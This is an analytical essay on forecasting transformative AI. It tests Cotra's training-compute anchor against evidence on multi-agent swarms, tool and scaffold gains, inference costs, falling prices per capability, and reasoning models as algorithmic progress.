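| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Adapted for OpenAI's models | 100% |

The rise took eight months, but a training run of the size Cotra estimated had been possible for years. Ord's round figures for GPT-4, released in 2023, are 1e12 parameters and 1e13 tokens, which would imply 6e25 FLOP of pretraining. The true figure is lower if only some of the parameters were active for each token. But GPT-4 was trained mostly on text, whereas Cotra's estimate was for a small network that practised learning games. Total compute is a poor guide to when an ability will appear unless the forecaster also knows what the training consisted of.

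ARC-AGI-3 is also easier than Cotra's example in some ways. The games are abstract and need no quick reactions, while an ordinary video game may take hours to learn and require sight and timing. The score counts actions but not the thinking between them. A model that writes 10,000 tokens before each of 100 moves has used 69 subjective hours at reading speed, so a high score does not mean it learned as fast as a person in Cotra's sense. GPT-6.2 Astra's two scores also differ by nearly 30 points because of the test setup alone.

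Even so, the scores weaken the argument that learning new skills requires horizons of months or years, because they can be explained without data points that last a year. Developers may have trained their models on many similar games, which is the kind of meta-learning Cotra described, but each data point would have lasted only as long as a game. Or the improvement may have come from training on other reasoning tasks, with skills from those tasks carrying over to unfamiliar games.

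A profession takes much longer to learn than one of these games. A model can keep what it discovers during a game in its working text, but over months of work it would have to summarise that text many times or update its parameters. A test in which a model learned an unfamiliar job over several months would give much more evidence about the long-horizon anchor.

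## Must a transformative system be one trained model?

Cotra used the cost of training one widely copied model as a proxy for the cost of a transformative system. In the 2021 interview with Filan, she said Open Philanthropy often pictured "one deep learning model or a cluster of deep learning models" with similar designs. She added that a collection of specialised models, perhaps with some hand-written software, might transform the economy sooner.

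The proxy combines three claims, and each could be false while the others hold.

| Claim | What would make it false |
|---|---|
| One model must be enough | Different models together have a transformative effect that none of them could have alone |
| One training run must dominate the cost | The project has to pay for many runs of similar size |
| The most capable model must pass a threshold | Weaker models make up for their limits with tools or by working together |

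The forecast date depends mostly on the cost and threshold claims. If a transformative system consisted of one expensive model and a thousand cheap ones, the claim that one model must be enough would be false, but the date would hardly change.

### Drexler's services

The engineer Eric Drexler made the best-known case against a single model in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He expected advanced AI to consist of "comprehensive AI services", many systems that each perform a bounded task such as translating a text or designing a circuit. In this picture, general ability belongs to the whole collection, because some services develop new ones when a new task comes up. AI research consists of such tasks, so automating them one at a time could speed up progress without anyone building a single general agent.

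Cotra partly agreed. She thought models trained on short tasks could automate more than 5% of economically valuable work, or make it much more efficient. Her examples were customer service, personal assistance, research assistance and repetitive factory work.

Her own formula shows how much compute specialisation might save. At a given horizon, training compute grows as P × P^0.8, or P^1.8, because F grows in proportion to the number of parameters, P. A model with a tenth of the parameters therefore needs about 1/63 of the compute. Ten specialists of that size would together need about a sixth of the large model's compute, which would bring the date forward by about two years on her 2020 trends. With more than about 63 specialists, the large model would need less compute. The saving would be larger if the specialists could also learn from shorter episodes.

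This calculation assumes that a specialist a tenth of the size can do its share of the work, and that the specialists together cover all of it. Any work that no specialist covers becomes a bottleneck. If specialists did 90% of a research project instantly and people did the rest at the old speed, the project would still take a tenth as long as before. DeepSeek and others now train separate experts in different domains but then merge them into one model, which suggests that they see an advantage in having the skills together.

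### What tools and scaffolds add

A model can also get help from ordinary software. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, estimated how much training compute such help is worth. Their measure, the compute-equivalent gain, compares two training runs:

**Compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C**

C is the compute used to train the model the technique is applied to, and C′ is the compute needed to train an equally good model without the technique. The table shows five of the reviewed techniques.

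| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original | Inference compute, relative to before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer: a calculator, a search engine and other tools | Over 20 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates | 0.1% | 1 |
| WebGPT: a web browser | Over 13 on one question-answering test | 0.01% | 1 |
| Retrieval of similar texts from a memory | Over 43 on one text-prediction dataset, lower on others | Under 3.3% | Under 1.1 |
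| Agent scaffold (LATS) | Over 10 on one programming test | None | About 80 |
| A verifier that picks the best of 100 solutions | Over 26 on one mathematics test | 0.05% | 200 |

Toolformer had 6.7 billion parameters and beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on several tests, although GPT-3 took about 20 times as much compute to train. Tools and memory bring such gains because the model no longer has to store every fact or do arithmetic itself. They add little to the compute needed to run it.

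The agent scaffold used about 80 times as much inference compute to achieve a gain equivalent to at least 10 times as much training compute. This exchange rate, at most 1.9 orders of magnitude of inference compute per order of magnitude of training compute, is similar to the rates for repeated attempts, so a forecaster who has already allowed for inference replacing training should not count this gain again.

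Davidson and colleagues worked from other researchers' published results and had little confidence in any single figure. The comparison with GPT-3 may overstate Toolformer's gain, because GPT-3 had too many parameters for its training text, and a better-planned run might have matched it with less compute. Most of the gains are also narrow. A calculator doesn't help a model negotiate, so it would be wrong to divide the requirement for a model useful across the economy by 20. If a fivefold gain did apply everywhere, it would lower the requirement by 0.7 orders of magnitude, equivalent to a little under two years on Cotra's trends.

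Scaffolds also give some support to the threshold claim. Davidson and colleagues note that many of the techniques work only once a model is large enough. For example, a search engine is useful only if the model can recognise that it needs one and understand the results.

### Errors and handoffs

Long tasks are the main reason to doubt that many weak agents can replace a strong one. Ord found that agents' success on longer tasks fits a constant failure rate for each minute the task would take a person, according to *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*. If h is the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, its chance of completing a task of length t is

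**2^(−t/h)**

An agent with an h of one hour would complete an eight-hour task 0.4% of the time. Splitting the work evenly among eight copies does not help by itself, because all eight must succeed, and the chance of that is also 0.4%.

Checking each part separately greatly reduces the work needed. Suppose a perfect checker examines each one-hour part and allows up to five attempts at it. All eight parts then come out right 78% of the time, and the agents do less than 16 hours of work on average. If the checker could examine only the finished whole, the agents would need 256 attempts on average, or about 2,000 hours of work. How much dividing a task helps therefore depends on whether its parts can be checked separately and whether any agent is good enough to check them.

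Most swarms are copies of one model, and copies are likely to share blind spots. Developers can reduce this problem by mixing models, which is a reason to doubt that one model is enough, even a strong one. Cursor used reviewers that differed in model, training and access to the work, and found that each caught errors the others missed.

Dividing work among agents also adds overhead. According to *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026), a single agent that performs k steps in a fixed order has only those steps to carry out, since it already knows the result of each one. A team must also carry out every handoff. If a handoff loses details, the next agent starts from a worse position and passes on an even worse one. For work of this kind, the paper advises using several agents only where a handoff brings in new observations or abilities.

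### Where more agents help

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues at Google and MIT, 2025) is the largest controlled comparison of single agents with teams of agents. It covers four kinds of team and 260 combinations of model, team structure and test, with roughly the same computing budget for single agents and teams. In an independent team, the agents work separately and a program combines their answers. In a centralised team, one agent directs the rest, and in a decentralised team, they all talk to one another. A hybrid team has a director and some direct conversation between the other agents.

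| Test | One agent's success rate | Best team | Change with the best team | Change with the worst team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | Centralised, 63.1% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | Decentralised, 34.7% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | Decentralised, 66.4% | +6% | −11% |
| Work in a computer terminal | 34.4% | Independent, 35.0% | +2% | −19% |
| Software engineering | 52.2% | Hybrid, 51.1% | −2% | −15% |
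| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | Hybrid, 34.6% | −39% | −70% |

The average change across all the teams was −0.3%. Financial analysis benefited because the agents could study company filings, news and operations at the same time. The Minecraft tasks were short sequences of steps, such as looking up a recipe, moving the materials and crafting the object. One team assigned an agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that everyone could already see, so only the third agent did necessary work.

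Kim and colleagues estimate that adding agents tends to hurt once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. This rule is loose, since the office tasks had the highest single-agent score and still improved slightly with the best team. The full statistical model also explains only 37% of the variation in results it was not fitted to. The model was better at predicting which structure would work best, and was right in 87% of held-out cases.

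The study also reports that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures are easy to misread because they measure extra work caused by coordination failures, which the researchers estimated from the agents' transcripts, rather than failed tasks. Teams failed tasks only 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents.

The study is also a limited guide to later systems. The teams had at most four agents, the newest models were from 2025, and each combination attempted only 20 tasks on the software and terminal tests. The fixed budget makes it a fair test of whether teamwork itself helps, but a developer may choose a team in order to use more compute. According to Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together*, Anthropic's multi-agent research system scored 90.2% higher than a single Claude Opus 4 agent on the company's internal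 test while using 3.75 times as many tokens. That result does not separate the benefit of teamwork from that of the extra tokens.

Training a model to direct others may help more than choosing a better team structure. Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 this way, and Doubleword's *Agent swarm* reports a gain of 17.8 percentage points over a single agent on a web research test. The best team in Kim and colleagues' study gained 2.9 points on a related test. In *The Dot and the Swarm* (2026), the management researcher Ethan Mollick concludes that models can learn to organise the work themselves, although he had expected people to have to design teams of agents as carefully as they design companies. If he is right, part of what makes a team effective comes from training its members, which again favours the threshold claim.

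No general law describes how performance changes as a team of agents grows. *Scaling Large Language Model-based Multi-Agent Collaboration* reports an S-shaped curve, in which performance rises quickly and then levels off. In a simple game from Engelland's *What a flag game teaches us about building better agent teams* (2026), accuracy peaked with few agents and fell as more were added.

How useful a swarm of agents is also depends on its goal. *Predictable Swarm Scaling* (Chai, 2026) simulates tasks whose later steps depend on earlier ones, and scores a swarm either by the share of steps it finishes or by its single best result. *SwarmWorld* (Downes, 2026) describes experiments by Pal, Wang and Buehler with agents that shared a simulated world. Interaction helped most when the agents had to build and maintain a whole set of technologies, and less when they only had to find one record-setting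 object. Economic growth looks more like building and maintaining many technologies, although a simulated world is weak evidence about a real economy.

### What ten times more agents are worth

Ord's *Swarm Scaling*, as summarised by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 475*, treats a swarm of agents as another way of using inference compute. Using ten times more agents helps only about as much as giving one agent three to five times more tokens, because agents get in one another's way, as people do in large teams. In general, n agents perform as well as one agent with n^λ times as many tokens as each of them has, so the three-to-five range puts λ between about 0.5 and 0.7.

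| Agents | Equivalent increase in one agent's tokens | Total tokens needed for the same result, relative to one agent |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 to 2.6 times | 1.5 to 2 times |
| 10 | 3 to 5 times | 2 to 3 times |
| 100 | 10 to 25 times | 4 to 10 times |
| 1,000 | 32 to 126 times | 8 to 32 times |

On Ord's figures, the main benefit of a swarm is speed. Four agents used about twice as many tokens in total as one agent for the same performance, but each wrote only half as many as the single agent, so in theory they could finish in half the time. Kim and colleagues' teams used 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens as a single agent for the same performance, which suggests that Ord's rate does not overstate the extra tokens small teams need. It may overstate them for very long work, since Ord expects a single chain of thought to become less productive once it passes about a million tokens.

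A swarm can therefore replace some training compute, but little relative to its size. At the exchange rate of 1.2 measured in the board game Hex, 100 agents would be worth a 7- to 15-fold increase in training compute. No number of copies helps if the model has no realistic chance of making progress.

Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks the returns may grow as developers learn how to get agents to coordinate. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam (2026) doubts that large swarms of agents will bring dramatic increases in ability. Ord had hoped to find a lower λ, because that would make an intelligence explosion less likely.

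Ord's rule is probably too pessimistic for work that divides cleanly. Suppose 1,000 agents search a large scientific database for a day. One agent would need 2.7 years to do the same work, but under the rule, their combined output equals only 32 to 126 days of one agent's work. The agents can search separate parts of the database with little need to communicate, so the true figure is probably much closer to 2.7 years.

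A discovery from such a search would be weak evidence against the threshold claim if scientists had chosen where to look and which results to pursue, because the swarm would have supplied labour but not judgment. If all the agents were copies of one strong model, the discovery would also be no evidence that different specialists could do without a strong general model.

### Strong planners and cheap workers

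Cursor tested a way to divide work between models of different strength, described in Lin, *Agent swarms and the new model economics*. Planner agents split a goal into pieces, and worker agents carry them out. A planner never writes code, so its context does not fill up with detail, and a worker needs to know only about its own piece. Lin suspects that this separation matters more than working in parallel.

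The swarms had to rebuild SQLite, a database program, in the programming language Rust. They had its 835-page manual but no source code, tests or internet access. Cursor then graded the result on millions of database queries, using a test suite the agents did not know about. It tried four combinations of models, each with an old and a new version of the scaffold.

After four hours, the new scaffold's databases answered 73% to 85% of the queries correctly, compared with 11% to 77% for the old one. All four of the new runs later reached 100%. With Grok 4.5 in both roles, the old swarm had more than 70,000 conflicting edits in under two hours, and its code contained three separate SQL packages. The new swarm had fewer than 1,000 conflicts in four hours. Since the models were the same, the difference came from the scaffold, which prevented planners from deciding the same question twice and had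 a neutral agent settle conflicting edits. Workers had settled them badly because they tended to overwrite the other agent's change or abandon their own.

Quality was similar across the combinations, but the costs were not.

| | GPT-5.5 in both roles | Opus 4.8 plans, Composer 2.5 works |
|---|---|---|
| Planners | $1,192 | $928 |
| Workers | $9,373 | $411 |
| Total | $10,565 | $1,339 |

In the cheaper run, the planner produced a small fraction of the tokens but accounted for about two thirds of the cost. But a better planner does not always save money. Fable 5 cost slightly less than Opus 4.8 as a planner, but its workers used several times as many tokens, so the run cost substantially more overall.

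These results are good evidence that most of the agents on a large software project can be much weaker than the best one. They are weaker evidence that the best one has to be strong, because Cursor never tried a cheap model as the planner. Cursor also ran Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 alone but graded those attempts only informally, so the trial cannot establish what the swarm achieved that one agent could not. SQLite's source code is also public, so the models had probably seen it in pretraining, and the planner would have to do more on a project with no existing solution.

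Cursor wanted to include the newest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but swarms using it went into runaway spirals with the existing instructions, so the company went back to GPT-5.5. A threshold for planners would therefore have to include how well the model works with a particular scaffold, which training compute does not measure.

### Adding up a planner and a worker

A forecaster could measure such a system's compute by its largest training run, by the sum of its training runs, or by training and inference together. Suppose a planner has 2 trillion active parameters and took 1e27 FLOP to train, and a worker has 100 billion and took 1e25. In a project of a billion tokens, the planner generates a tenth and the workers generate the rest. At two FLOP per parameter for each token, the planner uses 4e20 FLOP and the workers use 1.8e20, so the planner accounts for 69% of the computation, much as it did in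 Cursor's cheaper run. If the planner did all the work, the project would take 4e21 FLOP.

| What the forecaster counts | Planner does everything | Planner with workers |
|---|---|---|
| Largest training run | 1e27 | 1e27 |
| All training runs | 1e27 | 1.01e27 |
| All training, plus a million projects | 5e27 | 1.6e27 |

Adding the worker raises the training total by 1%, and the compute saved on each project offsets this after about 3,000 projects. Counting all the training runs instead of only the largest therefore hardly changes the date at which a developer could afford to build the system, so Cotra's single run is a good approximation even though the system contains two models. For widespread use, the worker cuts total compute, including inference, by two thirds, and a forecast that counts only training would miss this.

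The total compute of all the training runs is the safer choice for forecasting the date, since whoever builds the first transformative system needs all its parts. This total is at most the largest run's compute multiplied by the number of models. Ten specialist models that each took the same compute to train would require ten times the compute of one, which would delay the forecast date by about two and a half years on Cotra's trends. If they all started from one pretrained model, that model's training would count only once and the delay would be shorter.

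We can't tell from either total how capable the planner has to be. As *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs* argues, large swarms of models below Cotra's threshold will probably exist before any model passes it, because running a model takes far less compute than training it. If good scaffolds and reliable checking let such a swarm do transformative work, her forecast date is too late, by an amount that depends on how far below the threshold the swarm's best model can be.

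## Is a transformative system affordable once its training run is?

Cotra dates transformative AI by the year in which some project could pay for the training run. But a trained model does nothing for economic growth until people run it, so the date is right only if running it is cheap. Cotra built this condition into her target. In the interview with Filan, she described a "virtual human" that could do remote work about as well, as quickly and as cheaply as a person, and said that training one would be enough for a transformation. Her forecast therefore leaves out the cost of running a model, which was the only cost the forecasters of the 1990s had looked at.

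A forecast anchored to training compute can safely leave out the cost of running the system if the hardware that trained the model can run a vast number of copies and each copy costs less than the worker it replaces. Long reasoning makes both conditions less likely to hold.

### From one training run to 420,000 tasks

Training on a token takes about 6 FLOP per active parameter, and generating one takes about 2. The hardware that trained a model can therefore generate three times as many tokens per second as it processed during training:

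**Tokens per second = 3 × D / N**

D is the number of training tokens, and N is the length of the training run in seconds. The formula is a simplified version of one in *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs*.

Suppose a training run uses 3e25 FLOP over 1e7 seconds, or about four months. Its hardware performs 3e18 FLOP per second. A model with about 350 billion active parameters takes about 7.1e11 FLOP per token, so the same hardware can generate 4.2 million tokens per second. At ten tokens per second per task, the fastest rate Cotra considered, it can run 420,000 tasks at once.

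If long reasoning makes each task use 30 times as many tokens, the hardware can keep up with only 14,000 tasks. The developer could still run 420,000 at once, but each would take 30 times as long, so the hardware would finish no more work in a day.

The compute used for a larger training run can also run more copies of the trained model. If developers divide extra compute equally between parameters and data, a training run 100 times larger supports ten times as many copies.

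| Training run | Tasks at once, ten tokens a second each | Tasks at once with 30 times as many tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 3e25 FLOP | 420,000 | 14,000 |
| 3e27 FLOP | 4.2 million | 140,000 |
| 3e29 FLOP | 42 million | 1.4 million |

The Cold Takes figure of several hundred million copies is based on a training run of 1e30 FLOP and a model that runs on 1e14 FLOP per second. At Cotra's central value of 1e16 FLOP per second, the same training compute would run about 3 million copies for a year. If each copy also needed 30 times as much compute for its work, the number would fall to about 100,000.

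The condition is therefore least likely to hold if transformative AI arrives early, from a fairly small training run. A developer who replaces training compute with inference compute can run fewer copies, both because the training hardware is smaller and because each task takes more compute. If the training run is ten times smaller and each task takes ten times more compute, the training hardware can handle a hundredth as many tasks.

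Even these figures are somewhat too high. Chips generate text less efficiently than they process it in pretraining, which could halve the number of copies. The hardware is also unlikely to be available for running copies, because the developer needs it to train the next model. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* makes this objection and guesses that AI companies will use about 60% of their compute to serve customers, 30% to train the next model and 10% for experiments.

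This second problem would probably cause a delay of months, not years. Investors who paid for a speculative training run would have good reason to pay as much again once the model had proved valuable. The compute a project can afford doubles in about nine months anyway on Cotra's 2020 trends, which include improvements in algorithms.

The number of copies needed depends on how the model speeds up growth. Fourteen thousand simultaneous tasks are far too few to replace workers across the economy, but they could add a great deal of labour to AI research. But Inference Magazine points out that copies doing research compete with experiments for the same compute. If an automated researcher's ideas are no better than those of the best people, the company may be better off using the compute for experiments.

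### What an hour of work would cost

Each copy of a model can be expensive to run even when there is enough hardware for many copies. A model that runs on 1e16 FLOP per second uses 3.6e19 FLOP in an hour. At Cotra's 2020 prices, about 1e17 FLOP per dollar, that hour would have cost $360, more than most people earn in an hour. If the price of computation halves every two and a half years, as she assumed, it would cost about $4 by 2036.

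If each hour of work takes 30 times as much computation, the 2036 figure rises to about $130, roughly the cost of an hour of a software engineer's work. By 2050 it would be less than $3. Leaving out running costs was therefore a reasonable simplification for Cotra's median date, but it is much riskier for a forecast of the late 2020s or 2030s.

Ord objects that inference costs recur with every task, however many users there are. A developer pays for a training run only once and can spread the cost over every user. If a run costs $1 billion and users give the model 10 billion tasks, training adds ten cents to the cost of each. Since reinforcement learning helps largely by making longer outputs useful, Ord expects progress to bring a lasting rise in the cost of using AI.

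The standard example is OpenAI's o3, which cost roughly $3,000 per task to run on the ARC-AGI-1 visual puzzles at its highest setting in December 2024. That figure was an estimate, because OpenAI had not yet set a public price for the model. At $3,000 each, 400 million tasks would cost $1.2 trillion. If the first human-level system were this expensive to run, its developer could not pay for hundreds of millions of copies, even if it had been able to afford the training.

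### How fast does the cost fall?

Epoch AI agrees that the recurring cost can be large at first, but doubts that it will stay large. Developers train smaller models to match the abilities of larger ones, teach models to reason more concisely, and reduce the computation and memory each token needs. Chips also improve. Epoch AI estimates that, altogether, the cost of a fixed capability falls very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. At the faster rate, a job that costs $50,000 when an AI can first do it would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 after two years.

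Its main example is FrontierMath, the test of expert mathematics. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27%. In December, GPT-5.2 reached the same score with about 5 million. Because GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, the cost fell only about threefold. At that rate, the cost would fall 5.2-fold in a full year, which is at the lower end of Epoch AI's range.

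Ruiloba Portilla's median estimate is far higher, at 73-fold a year. Both estimates account for the price of a token and the number of tokens, but they compare different models and tests. Epoch AI's example compares two models from one company on a single hard test. Ruiloba Portilla used an index of many tests, set several score levels, and tracked the cheapest model to have reached each level so far. The first model to reach a level is often a large one whose developer cared little about cost, so the cost falls sharply when smaller models reach the same level.

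One of his levels starts with o1, which generated many tokens at a high price per token. When he weighted more precise trends more heavily, the average fall in cost across levels was 32,000-fold a year, but it was 27-fold without the o1 level.

The method used to fit the trend can matter just as much. On Aider Polyglot, a programming test, three standard ways of fitting a line to the same data give halving times of 2.4, 1.4 and 1.0 months, or yearly falls of about 31-fold, 360-fold and 3,200-fold.

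Comparisons over short periods can mislead too. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) compares GPT-5.6 Luna, a budget model, with GPT-5.5, OpenAI's flagship from eleven weeks earlier. Luna's tokens cost a fifth as much, and if prices kept falling at that rate, they would fall 2,000-fold in a year. But Luna scored lower on 14 of the 23 tests that both models took, so the comparison doesn't show how fast the price of a fixed capability fell. Over the six years from GPT-3 to Luna, the price of an input token fell 60-fold, or about twofold a year, though Luna is a much better model than GPT-3.

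The most useful evidence on the gap comes from *Razavi-Bench* (2026), a test of reasoning about analog circuits. On questions that models answered correctly both before 2026 and since July 2026, the median cost of a correct answer fell only from 5.2 to 3.9 cents, while the cost of reaching a given overall score fell sharply. Cheaper models could answer more of the questions, but answers to any one question had become longer and more expensive. The cost of reaching a score can therefore fall faster than the cost of some of the tasks behind it.

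For a transformative system, 5- to 10-fold is the safer assumption, because its hardest work would probably resemble FrontierMath more than the average question in a broad index. Epoch AI also warns that small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to be brittle and to do better on benchmarks than in other work, and that models below some size may be unable to do general agentic work. Epoch AI's earlier estimates of falling prices had a median of 50-fold a year, but it now considers them less than ideal evidence because they did not account for reasoning models.

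### First existence and wide use

A forecast of when AI will first do something can thus differ from a forecast of when people will use it widely. Suppose the first system able to do a certain job costs C₀ per task, people would use it widely at a cost of C₁, and the cost falls by a factor of r each year. The delay in years is

**log(C₀ / C₁) / log r**

| Cost of the first system, relative to an affordable one | Cost falls 5-fold a year | Cost falls 10-fold a year | Cost falls 73-fold a year |
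|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 17 months | 12 months | 6 months |
| 100 times | 34 months | 24 months | 13 months |
| 1,000 times | 52 months | 36 months | 19 months |

A system that starts at o3's $3,000 per task and becomes useful at $3 falls in the last row. A three-year delay is longer than the two and a half years that an order of magnitude of training compute represents on Cotra's trends.

The delay matters less for work that needs doing only once. A company might pay a million dollars for the design of a better chip or an important drug, because everyone can then use the result, but each customer-service call has to be cheap. If AI speeds up growth mainly through research, the effects could begin soon after the first system exists, whereas growth from replacing ordinary labour would have to wait for lower prices.

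Cottier's *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* reports that finding out what the best models can do is becoming more expensive, because they perform better the more one spends on running them, while advanced abilities are becoming cheaper for everyone else. Scores on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, have improved only about half as fast at a fixed cost as they have overall. On *Razavi-Bench*, all 150 answers together cost less than $3 for a score of 88% and about $8 for 95%, but the last 3.5 points to the top score cost another $20.

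A forecaster therefore needs different measures to date a transformative system's first existence and its wide use. METR (2026) distinguishes an agent's score at a fixed level of spending, its score once more spending brings little improvement, and the spending it needs to reach a fixed score. The second measure is best for dating first existence, and the third for dating wide use. METR's time horizons are of the second kind, so they show what is possible, even if it is not yet economical.

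The prices users pay may also misrepresent costs. According to Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* (2026), AI companies have kept prices low to attract users and may have to raise them as they prepare to go public. Demand could also push prices up. In May 2026, Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to generate them. Even so, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts growth in that capacity for agentic work at 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing capacity.

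### Agents and wages

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), Ord asked whether agents were becoming less competitive with people as they took on longer tasks. He defined an agent's hourly cost as the cost of a task at its 50% time horizon, divided by the time a person would need for it. If the horizon and the cost of the task both triple, the hourly cost stays the same. If the cost grows faster than the horizon, AI may be able to do the longest tasks well before it makes financial sense to use it for them.

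Ord estimated these costs from METR's chart of time horizon against spending. The human engineers cost $120 an hour. At the task lengths where each agent was cheapest per hour, the agents ranged from 40 cents an hour (Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) to $40 (o3). Hourly costs were much higher on longer tasks. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, and o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half. Ord called this moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially. He also warned that METR had estimated the OpenAI models' prices from o1's, which may have made those models look several times too expensive.

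A larger problem with the method is that the chart shows the spending limit for each task, not what the agent spends on a typical one. An agent's time horizon also rises when it completes tasks much longer than the horizon, so the limit has to be high enough to pay for those. Dividing this limit by the shorter horizon overstates the hourly cost. In METR's records of individual runs, GPT-5's successful attempts at tasks of one to two hours cost a median of $1.29, but on the chart GPT-5 needed a limit of more than $10 to reach a horizon in that range.

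In the same records, with runs of newer models up to 2026 added, a successful attempt at a task near a leading model's time horizon costs about 3% of what a human would cost. If human work costs $120 an hour, that is $3.60 for a task that takes a human an hour. The percentage has not risen as time horizons have grown. Even when agents are limited to 1/32 of the human cost of each task, the time horizon still doubles about every three months.

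This is much better evidence than Ord's estimate from the chart, but it has a bias in the other direction. The 3% covers only successful attempts, and agents may succeed mostly on the cheaper tasks of a given length. If half of all attempts fail and the failures cost as much as the successes, each success costs 6% of the human price. Someone also has to check which attempts succeeded. If each check takes a tenth of the time a person would need to do the task, the two checks per success add 20% of the human price, more than three times the cost of the AI.

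*Agent economics* argues that falling prices will not do much to extend the tasks for which agents are worth using. It starts from Ord's finding that an agent's chance of success halves with each additional time horizon, h, in the length of the task. The cost per success then rises exponentially with the length of the task, t, while a person's cost rises in proportion to it. If c is the agent's cost per hour of human work and w is the human wage, the agent is cheaper as long as

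**t < h × log₂(w / c)**

When c is 3% of w, agents are cheaper for tasks up to about five times the time horizon. A tenfold fall in price raises this limit only to about 8.4 times the horizon, while a tenfold increase in the horizon makes the longest such task ten times longer, so in this model reliability matters far more than price. The model overstates the benefit of repeated attempts because it assumes that checking is free, and it understates what good scaffolds can do because it assumes that nobody can check parts of a task separately.

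Low running costs also don't help if a system's work isn't good enough. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

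## Are the gains from reasoning algorithmic progress or a break with the framework?

Cotra's forecast accounts for better training methods only through its trend in algorithmic progress, in which the computation needed for a given result halves every two to three years. If reasoning models are a large but ordinary improvement in algorithms, a forecaster can speed up that trend and keep the rest of the method. But if reasoning changed how ability depends on training compute, speeding up the trend would be the wrong correction.

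An ordinary improvement acts as a multiplier on training compute:

**S_new(C) = S_old(m × C)**

C is training compute, S_old and S_new are the scores that models reach with the old and new techniques, and m is the multiplier. If m is 10, a model using the new technique scores as well as one using the old technique with ten times the training compute, and a forecaster can add the technique to the trend as a single number. This works only if m is similar across tasks and across small and large training runs. It fails if, for example, m is 1 on some tasks and 100 on others. It also fails if models trained the old way would level off below the new score, because then no value of m satisfies the equation.

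### Epoch AI's estimate

The multiplier m is the compute-equivalent gain, the measure that Davidson and colleagues used for tools and scaffolds. Epoch AI estimated it for reasoning in 2025, nearly a year after OpenAI introduced o1. The researchers fitted an S-shaped (sigmoid) curve to the training compute and benchmark scores of models from one family, such as OpenAI's GPT series. They then paired a reasoning model with the conventional model it probably started from. They used the curve to estimate how much pretraining compute would produce the reasoning model's score, and divided that by the conventional model's compute.

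Suppose ten times the compute triples the odds of a right answer. A conventional model that scores 50% would then need ten times the compute to reach 75% and 100 times to reach 90%. A reasoning model that scores 90% therefore has a gain equivalent to 100 times the compute. If it scored 87%, the gain would be only 54 times, so a small error in a high score greatly changes the estimate.

On GPQA Diamond, o1's gain over GPT-4o was about 9. Epoch AI repeated the calculation on two mathematics tests and with other OpenAI reasoning models, up to o3. It also compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The gains ranged from 1 to 100, with a central estimate of around 10. Epoch AI thought the gain on these tests plausibly exceeded the gain from the transformer, the network design behind modern language models. Yet the reasoning models probably took less than 20% more training compute than the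 conventional ones.

On Cotra's trend, a tenfold gain would take seven to ten years.

Part of the gain comes from inference, though. Epoch AI credited training and longer thinking about equally, a split that Ord later disputed. If the total gain is a factor of 10, an equal split makes each worth a factor of about three. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 10 to 20 times as many tokens with extended thinking as without it. An ordinary algorithmic improvement reduces the compute needed for training without increasing the compute needed to use the model. Here m depends on how much compute the user devotes to each answer, so it is only partly a multiplier on training compute.

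Epoch AI called its estimates highly uncertain. It had few models to fit the curves to, and some test questions may have leaked into the training data. It also partly guessed which base model each reasoning model started from. For example, o3 may have started from GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-4o. The method tends to underestimate the gain, because the newer models on each curve had better algorithms as well as more compute. It attributes their whole improvement to compute, and so underestimates how much compute it would take to match the reasoning model. Some of the larger gains imply training runs that nobody could carry out, because not enough text exists.

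The gain also varied between tasks. With its largest thinking budget, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained four times as much on a practice version of the AIME competition as on GPQA Diamond. Reasoning models showed essentially no improvement on about a tenth of the benchmarks that Epoch AI examined. They hardly improved at creative writing or at working out where a photograph was taken.

Epoch AI suspected that reasoning helps most when a computer can check the answer, which gives training a clear signal. But this doesn't explain why o1 beat GPT-4.5 on AidanBench, a test of creative, open-ended answers. GPT-4.5 was a conventional model with a reputation for good writing, and it probably had more training compute. Most benchmarks favour tasks with checkable answers, so the share of paid work that gained nothing from the first reasoning models was probably higher than a tenth.

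### How constant were earlier algorithmic gains?

Earlier algorithmic progress doesn't pass a strict version of the test either. Cotra based her trend mainly on a study of image recognition by Hernandez and Brown. As Astral Codex Ten describes it, they found that the best model of 2019 needed about 44 times less compute than AlexNet, a 2012 network, to recognise images equally well, which means the compute needed halved every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for a transformative model because researchers could optimise directly for a benchmark but not for such a model. Later research found that the pace of algorithmic progress varies about tenfold between easy tasks and hard ones, and image recognition at AlexNet's level was an easy one.

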